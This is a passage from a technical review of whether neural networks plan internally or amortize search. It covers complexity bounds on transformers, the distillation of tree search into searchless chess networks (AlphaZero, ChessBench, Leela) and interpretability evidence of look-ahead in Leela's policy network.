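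Ginsberg recognized that useful plans might be far smaller than average, but thought it was up to Schoppers to show it. Ginsberg also warned that a designer can hide the planning in the sensors, since a sensor that reports "take action 1 now" makes any plan small. More awkwardly for Ginsberg, the same counting argument seems to apply to planning programs, because a computer is itself a collection of gates. Ginsberg admitted this and gave only one reason to expect planners to do better, an intuition that people solve such problems by "figuring out what to do".

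### Compact reactions and caches

In *Penguins Can Make Cake*, Chapman (1989) replied that the counting argument would also prove vision impossible, because computing an arbitrary function of an image takes a circuit whose size is exponential in the number of pixels. Vision works because images have structure, and Chapman expected action to work for the same reason. Chapman supported this with a working program, Blockhead, which copies a stack of labelled blocks. Chapman ran it with 45 blocks, which can be arranged in 45! (about 10^56) configurations. Blockhead acts correctly in all of them, and its central circuit has 152 gates.

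Blockhead uses a handful of visual markers, which work like fingers resting on the scene. One marker sits on the block it is copying. The program finds a block with the same letter, marks it, moves another marker to the top of any pile on that block, and puts blocks from the pile onto the table until the one it needs is clear. It never represents what is in the pile, because it will remove those blocks whatever they are. Blockhead can therefore handle nearly all of the 10^56 configurations with the same few routines.

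The 152 gates don't include the visual system, which finds a block with a given letter in one operation and reads the simulated blocks directly. Blockhead also takes many steps on each block, and its markers give it a memory, so the same scene can lead to different actions. Chapman acknowledges this and counts memory as another reason why Ginsberg's argument fails. Blockhead shows that a small circuit can handle an astronomical number of situations if the task has structure and the circuit can run repeatedly. A network that must answer in one pass can exploit only the structure. Chapman, whose aims were close to those of the robot builder Rodney Brooks, also accepted that many tasks require making and using plans.

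Schoppers (1989), in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, argued more modestly that a universal plan is a cache, which uses space to save time. Schoppers disliked both extremes of that trade-off but defended using more space. Schoppers (1994), in *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*, estimated how much space such plans need. A world of N blocks has roughly N^N states, but universal plans for it grow only in proportion to N³, because their rules contain variables. One rule for clearing block x covers every block that x could stand for. With nine blocks, N^N is about 387 million and N³ is 729. In Schoppers's general formula, the expected size of a plan is w/log w raised to some exponent, where w is the number of states. Without variables the exponent is 1, which for w = 2^n gives the 2^n/n of the counting argument. The exponent falls as each variable can stand for more objects.

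The two sides of the dispute ended up partly agreeing. *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (Ginsberg, 1989) distinguishes plans that specify an action for every situation from caches, which cover only some situations and mainly store the results of earlier planning. Ginsberg had already accepted that an agent could prepare for all the reasonably likely contingencies, provided that it replans when something unlikely happens. A network trained on search results is such a cache, because its training objective gives most weight to common states. But unlike an ordinary cache, which can signal a missing entry, the network outputs a move for any position, and the usual objective doesn't train it to flag positions that need a search.

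### From size to depth

The counting argument also leaves out a difference between a network and a search program, which is how many steps each can run in sequence. A circuit of roughly T log T gates can compute whatever a program computes in T steps. A million-step search therefore becomes a circuit of about 20 million gates, fewer than many networks have parameters. But the circuit may need to be about T layers deep, because each step of the program can depend on the one before.

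Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer of fixed depth can compute only functions in a class called TC⁰. They assumed that the numbers inside the network have a precision of order log n bits for an input of n tokens, the units (such as words or board squares) that a transformer processes. That is enough for a number to point to any place in the input but too little to hold the whole input.

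TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve using threshold gates. A threshold gate takes any number of inputs and checks whether at least (or at most) k of them are 1. Constant depth means that the number of layers doesn't grow with the input length, and polynomial size means that the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of that length. In Merrill and Sabharwal's version, one simple procedure must also generate the circuits for all input lengths. These circuits can add up or sort a long list of numbers, because most of the work can be done in parallel. They probably can't do work in which each step depends on the result of the previous one. Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that any architecture as parallel as the transformer has this limitation, and parallelism makes large-scale training practical. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024)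 extends the bound to levels of precision far higher than those used in practice.

Chess and Sokoban have finitely many positions on a board of fixed size, so complexity theorists study versions whose boards can grow. Deciding who wins on an n-by-n chess board is complete for EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in exponential time, meaning it is as hard as anything in the class. Deciding whether a Sokoban level has a solution is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Both classes are provably larger than Merrill and Sabharwal's version of TC⁰, so no fixed-depth transformer of the kind they study can solve either problem exactly at every size. Finding optimal solutions to sliding-tile puzzles on an n-by-n board is also NP-hard, as Bylander (1994) notes.

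But most of the same barriers also limit ordinary programs, as the table shows. In the table, L is the class of problems solvable with logarithmic memory, P is the class solvable in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose solutions a program can check in polynomial time. Most complexity theorists believe that every "if" condition in the table is true.

| Problem, for inputs of any size | One pass of a fixed-depth transformer | Program running in polynomial time |
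|---|---|---|
| Does a path connect two points in a graph? | Impossible if TC⁰ is smaller than L | Possible |
| What is the shortest solution to a sliding-tile puzzle? | Impossible if TC⁰ is smaller than NP | Impossible if P is smaller than NP |
| Does a Sokoban level have a solution? | Impossible | Impossible if P is smaller than PSPACE |
| Who wins from a chess position? | Impossible | Impossible |

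Stockfish can't solve generalized chess in polynomial time either, so the hardness of chess is not a reason to prefer explicit search to a network. Graph connectivity is the only problem in the table where step-by-step computation has a clear advantage. It is also a simple form of planning if the points are states, the links are actions, and the question is whether any sequence of actions leads to the goal.

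The theorem also covers only exact answers on arbitrarily large inputs. Merrill and Sabharwal stress that a transformer may easily solve the same problems when the input is small. A real chess board has only 64 squares, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

### How much look-ahead a layer can add

Later results quantify these limits for inputs of limited size. A network can find long paths with few layers if each layer doubles the distance covered by the previous one. Suppose one layer stores, for each point in a graph, the set of points one step away. The next layer adds the sets stored for those neighboring points, which gives every point within two steps. Later layers reach four steps, then eight, then sixteen.

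Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, show that a transformer whose depth grows in proportion to log n can solve graph connectivity for inputs of any length n. By their calculation, every two extra layers double the size of graph the transformer can handle, from around a hundred points with 32 layers to more than a billion with 80. Widening the layers is a poor substitute, because the width would have to grow faster than any polynomial in n.

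Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, find the same effect in a transformer that carries out a depth-first search, and they give computer-checked proofs. The transformer writes down each point it visits, moves to an unvisited neighbour if there is one, and otherwise backtracks. Two layers are enough for this. One part of the second layer scores the unvisited neighbours, and another gives a lower score to the point from which the search arrived. With k layers, where k is at least 3, a transformer can also check before each move whether a neighbour leads to the goal within a total of

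L = 1 + 2^(k−3)

steps. Eight layers give 33 steps. The check establishes only that the goal is within reach, so the transformer may still choose a roundabout route. Ma and Sojoudi prove that such a transformer exists for every k, but their proof that training can find the search covers only the version with two layers, and they fixed the first of those in advance.

A network can also learn the doubling method without such help. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer transformer to name the next point on a path through graphs of up to 41 points. They traced its computation and found that successive layers merged sets of reachable points, for every point in the graph at once. The training data had to contain enough problems that needed many steps of look-ahead. A network trained on simple random graphs, most of which needed only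 one or two steps, did badly at five steps even though its training data included some five-step problems. Training also failed more often as the graphs got larger, and making the network bigger didn't fix this.

A chess network can't use doubling in the same way. The method works because the input lists every point and link, which gives the network somewhere to store a set of reachable points for each one. A chess network's input doesn't include the tree of possible continuations, which has some 810,000 lines at a depth of four moves. A transformer that reads the board square by square has 64 places to store intermediate results. It could follow one line of play, or a few, but each further move would probably take at least one more layer. Ma and Sojoudi's formula gives a horizon of 4,097 steps for a 15-layer network, which is meaningless as an estimate for chess. Ruoss and colleagues tested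 how much network depth helps in chess by varying the number of layers.

### What training finds

Even if a network could plan several steps ahead, training may not teach it to. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) measured this gap in *The Depth Ceiling* using star-shaped graphs, in which several branches of equal length lead out from a centre. The model has to name the first point on the branch that ends at the target. Nothing near the centre identifies that branch, so the model has to trace the whole branch in one pass. They trained each model on problems of a single length and gave it only the final answer to learn from, so it couldn't work up from easy cases to harder ones.

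A small eight-layer transformer learned to plan three steps, and GPT-4o reached five after fine-tuning. GPT-5.4, a March 2026 model that the researchers could prompt with examples but not fine-tune, reached seven with its written reasoning switched off. These figures are generous because they count any length at which a model did detectably better than chance. Models trained on six-step problems never did better than chance, but some that had learned shorter problems solved problems of up to eight steps. The main obstacle was therefore discovering the method, which fits what Saparov and colleagues found about the mix of training problems.

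Xu and colleagues also taught models to write out the path backwards from the target. With this help, models solved twenty-step problems after only 20 training updates. They then trained the small transformer to do without the written steps, a few at a time, until it worked out the path internally. It could then solve six-step problems perfectly on graphs with two branches, although it had never got beyond three steps when it learned from final answers alone. This is a small example of amortized planning, since training compressed an explicit procedure into one pass. The compression was only partly successful and didn't fully carry over to more complex graphs.

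When the small transformer succeeded on graphs with three or more branches, its attention was concentrated on the path from the target back to the centre. It was probably tracing that one path rather than comparing several, so none of this amounts to internal search.

### Recurrence and written steps

Merrill and Sabharwal point out that the TC⁰ bound no longer holds once a transformer reads its own earlier output. Each written step adds another forward pass, so the total depth grows with the length of the text, and the text also serves as a memory. In Ma and Sojoudi's search, the written trace is the only record of which points the transformer has already visited. With enough written steps, a transformer can in principle simulate any computer program, but learning to do so is harder. When Saparov and colleagues let their transformers write out a depth-first search, three layers were enough,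 but training still became more difficult as the graphs grew.

Recurrence adds depth without any written text. A looped transformer, for example, runs the same middle layers repeatedly. Merrill and Sabharwal show that, for connectivity, the number of passes through these layers needs to grow only as fast as log n, whereas the number of written steps has to grow faster. The Sokoban agent that Bush and colleagues examined is also recurrent, which makes it a better candidate for internal search than a 15-layer chess network.

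Ginsberg suggested in 1989 that cognitive behaviour might be behaviour that an agent can improve with more mental effort. By that standard, a network that chooses its moves in a single fixed pass isn't cognitive, however good the moves are, but a recurrent network could be.

### Can one pass contain a search?

Some researchers argue that training is unlikely to produce a powerful search inside these networks, so most of what the networks do must be amortized. They reason that direct optimization takes many iterations and has to branch, while a forward pass has a fixed length, no recurrence and no support for branching. Critics reply that this view of search is based on programs that explore a tree one node at a time, and that nobody knows which architectures a search requires.

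The critics are right that a search doesn't need recurrence. Saparov and colleagues' network has none. It explores all the branches of its graph in parallel, then picks a next step from which the goal is reachable. That comes close to the definition of internal search, although the network evaluates only whether the goal can be reached. Contrary to what some critics argue, language models' skill at imitating goal-directed people doesn't prove that something like search is happening inside them, because heuristics learned from enough data could produce the same behaviour.

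There are still good reasons to think that a single pass disfavours search in chess. With a 15-layer network, an MCTS of 400 simulations uses up to 6,000 layers of computation, much of it in sequence because each simulation's path depends on the results of earlier ones. A single pass through 15 layers can't reproduce this step by step. A search inside the pass would have to consider far fewer positions and evaluate each with far less computation than the whole network uses. It could still compare two or three candidate moves by following each for a few moves and using a stored estimate of the resulting position. No theorem about fixed depth rules out a search of that size on an ordinary chess board.

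## Performance after training on search and then playing without it

How well a fixed network can play chess in one pass has to be tested by experiment, because no theorem rules out good play. Researchers train a network on the output of a search program, then measure how well it plays without search. The best of these networks are strong players, but they are still several hundred rating points weaker than similar networks combined with search.

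### The training loop

The simplest way to compress a search is to copy a strong program that already exists. Expert Iteration, which Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, introduced, doesn't need a strong program at the start, because the search and the network improve each other. They tested it on Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on hexagonal cells and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. One round has four steps:

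1. The network plays against itself without searching, and the program collects positions from these games.
2. MCTS examines each position, with the network's policy steering the simulations towards moves it rates highly.
3. The program records what share of the visits went to each move, and training adjusts the network to reproduce those shares.
4. The new network becomes the guide for the search, and the next round begins.

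AlphaZero uses much the same loop, which *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes. Its training games use MCTS to choose the moves for both sides, so the positions come from games played with search. The network also learns to predict how each game ended. For a position s from a game with outcome z (1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss), training minimizes

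(z − v)² − sum over a of m(a | s) · ln π(a | s; θ) + c‖θ‖².

Here v is the outcome the network predicts and, as before, m is the search's visit shares and π is the network's policy. The middle term is the cross-entropy, and the last term penalizes large parameters.

Each round of search and training can build on the one before. Suppose a search looks five moves ahead from a promising position and finds that the position is lost, and the network then learns to give it a low value. A later search that stops at this position can use that value instead of searching the five moves again. Over many rounds, the network's values can therefore reflect consequences further ahead than any single search looked. In Anthony and colleagues' experiments, later networks playing without search were comfortably stronger than searches from earlier in training.

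### One update with three moves

Suppose a position has three legal moves and the network gives them probabilities of 20% (a knight move), 50% (a rook move) and 30% (a pawn move). A search with 200 simulations visits them 120, 60 and 20 times, so the target is 60%, 30% and 10%. The cross-entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.2 + 0.3 ln 0.5 + 0.1 ln 0.3) ≈ 1.29.

It can't fall below 0.90, the value it takes when the network matches the target exactly.

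The network computes a raw score for each move and converts the scores to probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their total. The slope of the cross-entropy with respect to each raw score is the network's probability minus the target, which gives −0.4, 0.2 and 0.2. A step of size 1 against the slope raises the knight move's score by 0.4 and lowers the other two by 0.2 each. The probabilities become 31%, 43% and 26%, and the cross-entropy falls to 1.09. The rook move still has the highest probability, so the network needs more updates to match the search.

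Real training can adjust a position's scores only by changing the network's parameters, which also changes the scores in every other position. Training on the result of one search can therefore improve play in positions that no search has examined, but it can also make play worse.

The update also alters the next search. Programs like AlphaZero choose which move to explore next by taking the highest value of

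Q(s, a) + k · π(a | s) · √N / (1 + n(a)),

where N is the number of visits to the position so far, n(a) is the number that went to move a, and k is a constant. With k = 1, N = 100 and n(a) = 9, the second term for the knight move rises from 0.20 to 0.31. The search will therefore look at the knight move sooner, though it can still reject the move if the resulting positions turn out badly.

Anthony and colleagues compared training on visit shares with training on the search's chosen move alone. Networks trained on 100,000 positions mispredicted the search's choice about equally often with either target, 47.7% of the time for visit shares and 47.0% for chosen moves. But the network trained on visit shares was 50 Elo points stronger, give or take 13. A player who is d Elo points stronger can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game, so 50 points means 57% and 400 points means 91%. Visit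 shares probably help because they penalize a network lightly for confusing two nearly equal moves and heavily for missing the only good move.

Training on another 300,000 positions from the network's own games added 120 points. The network then won 87 of 162 games against the search it had imitated, although that search ran 10,000 simulations per move. The network had compressed the search almost completely, but the search was weak because it had no network and evaluated positions by playing random moves to the end of the game. When the trained network guided the same kind of search, the combination won 97% of its games against the unguided version.

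### ChessBench

Ruoss and colleagues tried the same thing with a much stronger teacher, Stockfish 16. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in the positions from 10 million games that people played on Lichess. This produced 15.3 billion labels, which make up a dataset called ChessBench. Each label is a chance of winning, calculated from Stockfish's score. For example, an advantage of one pawn becomes a 59% chance.

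The study compared three things a network could learn to predict. An action-value network takes a position and a move and predicts the chance of winning after that move. A state-value network takes only a position, so to choose a move, a program has to use the rules to list the possible next positions and pick the one that is worst for the opponent. A behavioral cloning network predicts Stockfish's best move directly and needs only one pass.

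In small-scale tests on the same million games, the action-value network solved 83.3% of chess puzzles, the state-value network 77.5% and the cloning network 65.7%. Much of the action-value network's lead came from having about 30 times as many labels. When all three trained on 40 million examples, the two value networks were about equally strong and roughly 250 Elo points ahead of the cloning network. Ruoss and colleagues think that cloning does badly because its labels contain only the best move, and that training on the full distribution over moves would largely close the gap. This fits the result in Hex, where training on visit shares worked better than training on chosen moves.

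The main experiment used action-value networks with up to 270 million parameters. Memorized positions can't explain the results, since only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data. The table shows how the largest network did in a tournament against other programs. "Value only" means that a program tries each legal move and picks the one with the best value, without looking further ahead.

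| Player | Tree search during play | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChessBench network, 270 million parameters | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy only | No | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value only | No | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy only | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value only | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 simulations | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
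| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

The ChessBench network is rated 412 Elo points below the Stockfish setting that labelled its training data, so its expected score against that setting is about 9%. Search also adds 478 points to the better of AlphaZero's searchless versions and 440 to the better of Leela's. The labelling setting itself weakened Stockfish by giving every legal move equal time. With about the same total time, 1.5 seconds per position, but no such restriction, Stockfish reached 2935.

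On Lichess, the teacher was rated 2713 and the largest network 2299, both mostly from games against other programs. When the same network played only people, at fast time controls, it was rated 2895. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons for this difference of nearly 600 points. People resign lost positions that programs play on, people and programs rarely play each other and so their ratings may not be comparable, and programs punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. Strong human players who reviewed the games found that in most of its losses to programs, a single tactical blunder decided the game. Ruoss and colleagues call 2895 grandmaster level, but Miłosz and colleagues think that label goes beyond the evidence, since none of these networks has played at the slow time controls used for serious titles.

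The smallest network, with 9 million parameters, also played Fischer random chess, in which the back-row pieces start in shuffled positions. Its rating against programs fell from 2054 in ordinary chess to 1539. The pieces still move in the usual way, so a search could still calculate from the rules, while a network has to rely on what it learned from ordinary games.

### How much search remained

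The ChessBench player still uses a little explicit look-ahead. Its program runs the network on every legal move. It also checks whether the chosen move would repeat the position for a third time, which allows a draw, and if so sets that move's chance of winning to 50%.

Stockfish chooses some of the network's moves in won positions. Every forced mate in the training data is labeled as a 100% chance of winning, whether it takes two moves or twenty, so training does little to make the network favor quick wins. The network also doesn't remember its earlier moves, so it can drift from one winning plan to another until it makes a mistake. To prevent this, the program lets Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves when both the network and Stockfish give all five a winning chance above 99%. This should have little effect on the network's ability to reach winning positions, but its playing-strength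 ratings depend partly on Stockfish's ability to win from those positions.

Ruoss and colleagues also varied the number of layers, since a network that unrolls a search across its layers should benefit from more of them. They made deeper networks narrower to keep the number of parameters constant. Puzzle accuracy was 54.7% with 2 layers, 40.5% with 4, 79.5% with 8, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32.

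The jump in performance between 4 and 8 layers is what one would expect if a good move takes several steps to compute, but those steps needn't involve future moves. Working out which pieces attack and defend a square, and then whether an exchange there is worthwhile, also takes several steps. The levelling off after 16 layers is ambiguous. More look-ahead may not have helped the deeper networks, or their narrower layers may have hurt as much as the extra depth helped. The 4-layer network did worse than the 2-layer one, which suggests that training varied enough to make small differences unreliable.

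### The labelling bill

The break-even estimate of 510 million decisions given earlier ignored the time the network takes to choose a move. Ruoss and colleagues measured 57 milliseconds for the largest network and 1,525 for the Stockfish setting that produced the labels. Labelling took about 766 million seconds of computation, so the break-even point is

766,000,000 / (1.525 − 0.057) ≈ 522 million decisions,

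or about 13 million games at 40 moves per player. This still leaves out the training itself, which used 128 specialized chips for each large network.

The network compares much less favourably with a more efficient search. Leela with 400 simulations took 116 milliseconds per move and was some 560 points stronger than the ChessBench network. The network saves only 59 milliseconds per move over Leela, so it would need to play about 13 billion moves to save as much time as labelling its training data took, and it would play worse than Leela throughout. Ruoss and colleagues released the dataset, so the labelling time can be spread over every network trained on it.

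### Exchanging training for search

Smaller games make it easier to measure how much search a given amount of extra training can replace. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on Hex boards from 3×3 to 9×9. In the range where performance was still improving, ten times the training compute added about 500 Elo points, and a player with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of the games.

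Jones then varied the size of the search during play on the 9×9 board, from 1 node to 512. Each tenfold increase in training compute made up for about a fifteenfold reduction in search. At that rate, a player trained with 100 times the compute could search one node, which amounts to playing without search, and match an opponent that searches 225. The training games used searches of 64 nodes, so more training partly meant learning from the results of more searches.

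Jones had expected that gaining strength through search would take much less compute than gaining it through training. Jones's explanation is that a search only has to find a good move in one position, whereas training has to improve play across all the positions that might come up.

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found similarly regular gains from training compute and network size in Connect Four and Pentago. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that such regularities let researchers predict the best network size for a training budget. But the ratio of 10 to 15 comes from a board small enough for Jones's best players to match perfect play. The ratio could be quite different in chess, where searchless networks still play much worse than their teachers.

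Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, asked at which stage planning helps. They used MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that searches with a learned model instead of the given rules, on eight tasks that included video games, simulated robots, Sokoban and Go on a 9×9 board. They scaled the scores so that an untrained policy got 0% and the full system got 100%. A version that looked only one step ahead during training, and played without search afterwards, had a median score of 46.7%. Using a deeper search only to produce the training targets raised the median to 68.5%. Using the deeper search only to choose moves during training, so that the network learned from better games, gave a median of 66.7%.

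Hamrick and colleagues conclude that planning helps most during learning. They also found that shallow searches were enough for most tasks, and that planning two steps ahead did surprisingly well even in Go. These results seem to strongly support amortized planning, though they don't carry over neatly to chess, where removing search during play lowers a program's rating by hundreds of Elo points. The difference may be partly due to scoring. An occasional error has little effect on the total in a task that adds up rewards over a long episode, but a strong chess opponent can use it to win the game.

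### A stronger network and two mismatches

The strongest searchless chess networks now come from the Leela project. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token and adjusts which squares exchange information according to the position. A version with 191 million parameters was trained on games in which an earlier Leela network searched 600 nodes per move. In preliminary tests, the type of network used to generate the games made almost no difference, which suggests that the strength of the search matters much more.

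Playing from its policy in a single pass, the new network reached 2374 Elo, compared with 2299 on the same scale for the largest ChessBench network, and used about one fifty-sixth of the computation per move. It therefore doesn't depend on a program that scores every legal move. But when Monroe and colleagues added such a program, which tried each move and chose by the network's values, the rating rose to 2466 and puzzle accuracy rose from 93.5% to 97.2%, using about 20 times the computation. Explicitly looking one move ahead removed more than half of the puzzle errors, so the policy had not fully learned even the information available from the network's own values.

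Part of the reason may be two mismatches that Miłosz and colleagues identify between imitating search and playing without it. One is in the target and the other is in the positions. The target is noisy because a search visits some moves mainly to check them, and those visits count toward the target even if the moves turn out badly. The best move can also depend on who will play the rest of the game. For example, a sacrifice may win only if five exact moves follow. A player that searches at every turn will probably find them, but a player without search might do better with a quieter move.

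The mismatch in positions builds up over a game because each mistake takes the network into less familiar positions, where it is more likely to make another. Anthony and colleagues reduced this problem by taking new training positions from the network's own games, though some of the 120 points they gained could have come from having more data.

### Training further without search

Self-play without search should address both mismatches, since it rewards good results in the positions the network actually reaches. Miłosz and colleagues tried this by having the released Leela network play itself with one forward pass per position. Training raised the probability of moves that improved the network's predicted result, while a penalty discouraged it from dropping moves that the original network had rated highly. Without any such restraint, the network ended up playing almost only one opening line.

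After 2,000 training steps, the highest-rated version had gained 16.6 ± 8.3 Elo points. It won 361, drew 318 and lost 321 games against the original network. Its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9% to 94.7%, and its accuracy on mates in four rose from 77.2% to 81.1%. Miłosz and colleagues caution that picking the best of many versions probably exaggerates the rating gain.

The improvements came almost entirely from puzzles the original network had nearly solved. In 71% of the positions where it chose wrongly, the correct move was its second choice. Retraining fixed about 41% of the errors where the original network had given the correct move a probability above 30%, and none of the 390 where that probability was below 5%. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a near miss in the same network, which assigned 28.8%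 to an immediate checkmate and 35.8% to a pawn capture. So this short round of self-play mostly reordered moves that the network already ranked near the top. The results give little sign that it learned to look further ahead.

Longer training without search might achieve more. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, trained a Go network for five months from random play, without human games or search at any stage. If that network looks ahead, it can't have learned to by compressing a search.

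Miłosz and colleagues also trained a copy of the Leela network directly on puzzle solutions, again for 2,000 steps. Its accuracy on new puzzles rose to 96.8%, a gain about three times as large as any from self-play, but the network lost 258 Elo points. Against the original network it won 169 games, drew 101 and lost 730. Miłosz and colleagues attribute the drop in strength to the fact that every puzzle contains a winning combination, while most positions in a game don't, so a network trained only on puzzles may attack when it should defend or wait. Similarly, the self-play version with the best puzzle accuracy gained no playing strength.

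### What strength can reveal about mechanism

A network's rating is a poor guide to how it chooses moves. The largest ChessBench network and the older Leela policy had almost the same tournament rating, 2299 and 2292. But the ChessBench network learned from Stockfish's values and runs once for each legal move, while the Leela policy learned from MCTS and runs once per position. They also make different mistakes, since the ChessBench network solves 95.4% of puzzles and the Leela policy solves 88.6%.

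A rating reflects everything that affects results, including openings, judgement of quiet positions and the ability to finish won games. A network could gain 100 points by looking one move further ahead or by recognizing weak pawns more reliably, and its rating would be the same either way. A rating can also fall while look-ahead seems to improve, as the puzzle-trained network became better at positions that seem to require look-ahead but a much weaker player overall.

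Accuracy on forced mates is more informative, because the required depth is known. Miłosz and colleagues tested the original Leela network on 20,000 positions each for mates in one, two, three and four, and on 4,465 mates in five. A mate in five takes nine moves, five by the winner and four by the loser. The network had to find a mating move at each of its turns, so errors could compound.

That alone doesn't explain the decline, as a rough calculation shows. After a correct first move, a mate in five becomes a mate in four. If the remaining puzzle is about as hard as a typical mate in four, dividing the accuracy at depth five by the accuracy at depth four gives the accuracy on the first move.

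| Mate in | Whole solution correct | Estimated accuracy on the first move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 93.7% |
| 4 | 77.2% | 83.3% |
| 5 | 58.0% | 75.2% |

The first move itself becomes harder for the network to find as the mate gets deeper. If the network were equally accurate at every turn, the last column would stay level.

Partial look-ahead could produce this pattern. Suppose the network follows one line and, if it doesn't reach the mate, plays a familiar-looking move that is right 70% of the time. It would match the estimates if it reached the mate in 79% of mates in three, 44% of mates in four and 17% of mates in five. The decline would be gradual even if the network had a strict limit on how much it could look ahead in each position, because mates of the same length vary in difficulty. Some are a series of checks with only one legal reply,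 while others require an answer to many defences.

A bounded search could produce the same numbers. It might compare several lines and drop the less promising ones early to save computation, and a deeper mate would give it more chances to drop the winning line. If it kept that line in the same 79%, 44% and 17% of positions and guessed equally well in the rest, its accuracy would be identical at every depth. A learned reflex could also become less accurate with depth if deep mates are less familiar. Researchers can't separate these explanations by giving a single-pass network more computation per move.

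## Evidence from inside chess networks that choose a move in one pass

Researchers have looked at the activations of chess networks because accuracy on mating puzzles can't show how a network finds its move. In the first such result, Jenner and colleagues studied Leela Chess Zero's policy network without its usual tree search and found that it uses information about future moves in the puzzles they chose. Later studies have examined how far ahead such a network looks, how much this affects the move it plays, and whether it compares alternative lines.

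The Leela network is easier to examine than most because it treats the board as 64 tokens, one per square, and each square keeps its own activations from layer to layer. Each layer has 24 attention heads, which pass information between squares. The network scores a move from the final activations of two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one where it lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that it handles future moves in a similar way. If so, any information it computes about the rook's arrival on h4, two moves after the knight goes to g6, should be in the activations for h4.

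### Puzzles that a smaller network fails

Many good moves need no look-ahead, so a random sample of positions might show very little of it. Jenner and colleagues therefore started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, each with a single winning move and a principal variation of at least three moves. They discarded every puzzle in which a much smaller network, with 390,000 parameters, gave more than 10% probability to any move the solver has to find. They also discarded the puzzles that the full network failed, because they would not have known which line to look for. The opponent's reply also had to be fairly obvious, meaning that the small network gave it a probability of at least 50%. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

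This selection favours sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the square the solver just moved to, as when the pawn takes the knight on g6, compared with 47% in the original collection.

Activation patching also needs a second version of each position, nearly identical but with a different best move. A program generated a few hundred candidates per puzzle by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving one other piece. From the candidates that cut the full network's probability for the winning move to below 10% while hardly changing the small network's output, it picked the one that changed that output least. The reasoning is that a crude pattern would survive such a change, so any difference inside the full network probably relates to whatever the small one misses. That could be look-ahead, but the full network might also have better patterns, and the selection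 alone can't rule this out.

### Information on the square of a later move

Jenner and colleagues overwrote the activations of one square in one layer at a time and measured the change in the log-odds of the winning move, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is its probability. In layer 10, overwriting the landing square of the third move (h4 in the example) lowered the log-odds by 1.88 on average. A move with a probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, so its probability would fall to

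1 / (1 + e^1.88) ≈ 0.13,

or 13%. A move that started at 80% would fall to 38%.

For comparison, they found each puzzle's most important square other than the first move's landing square and the square where the two versions of the board differ. Overwriting it lowered the move's log odds by 0.55 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 37%. This comparison is demanding because choosing the largest of about 61 effects in each puzzle also picks up chance variation.

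The important square changes from layer to layer. In the early layers it is the altered square, where the two inputs differ. In the middle layers it is h4, and in the last few it is g6, which the network uses to choose the knight move. Information must therefore travel from h4 to g6, and a large share of it seems to go through a single attention head, number 12 in layer 12. For each of the 4,096 ordered pairs of squares, a head computes a weight that sets how much information one square takes from the other. The whole network has about 1.5 million such weights. In 29.8% of puzzles, this head's largest weight was the one that lets the first move's landing square take information from the third move's. Setting that one weight to zero lowered the winning move's log-odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, a drop that would reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. It did more damage than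 zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together.

Other heads seem to help with the consequences of the later move. Jenner and colleagues found that the weights of 78 of the 360 heads follow the movement of a knight, bishop or rook. If the third move puts a rook on h4, the rook heads could carry information about what a rook would attack from there. The researchers blocked this flow in puzzles whose lines continue beyond the third move, and the log-odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of them. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or the flow out of a random square, had little effect.

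They also trained a probe to predict which of the 64 squares the third move would land on, given the landing square of the first. Applied after layer 12, it was right 92% of the time. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a network with random parameters, so the probe couldn't have worked out most of the answers by itself.

In the puzzle, the rook gives mate on h4 only after Black's pawn has left the h-file by capturing on g6, although the activations on h4 could describe the present board, for example that a rook can reach h4 and that the enemy king is on the same file. Lin and colleagues traced a puzzle with the same three moves in BT4, a newer Leela network. They found activity that represents the pawn's cover of g6, activity on h4 that represents the rook's attack, and a late attention component that carries the information about the rook back to g6.

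This is hard to reconcile with a learned reflex. But the network may have learned the whole combination as a motif, with the rook's arrival as one of its parts. That would count as look-ahead, but the network would be recalling the continuation without working it out.

Jenner and colleagues make fairly modest claims. They tested only a single line of play, chose difficult positions, and don't describe the algorithm. Their effects were weaker in puzzles where the opponent replies on a different square. In those puzzles, zeroing the single weight in head 12 had less effect than zeroing the other 4,095, so the most striking evidence applies mainly to sacrifices.

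### How far ahead the network looks

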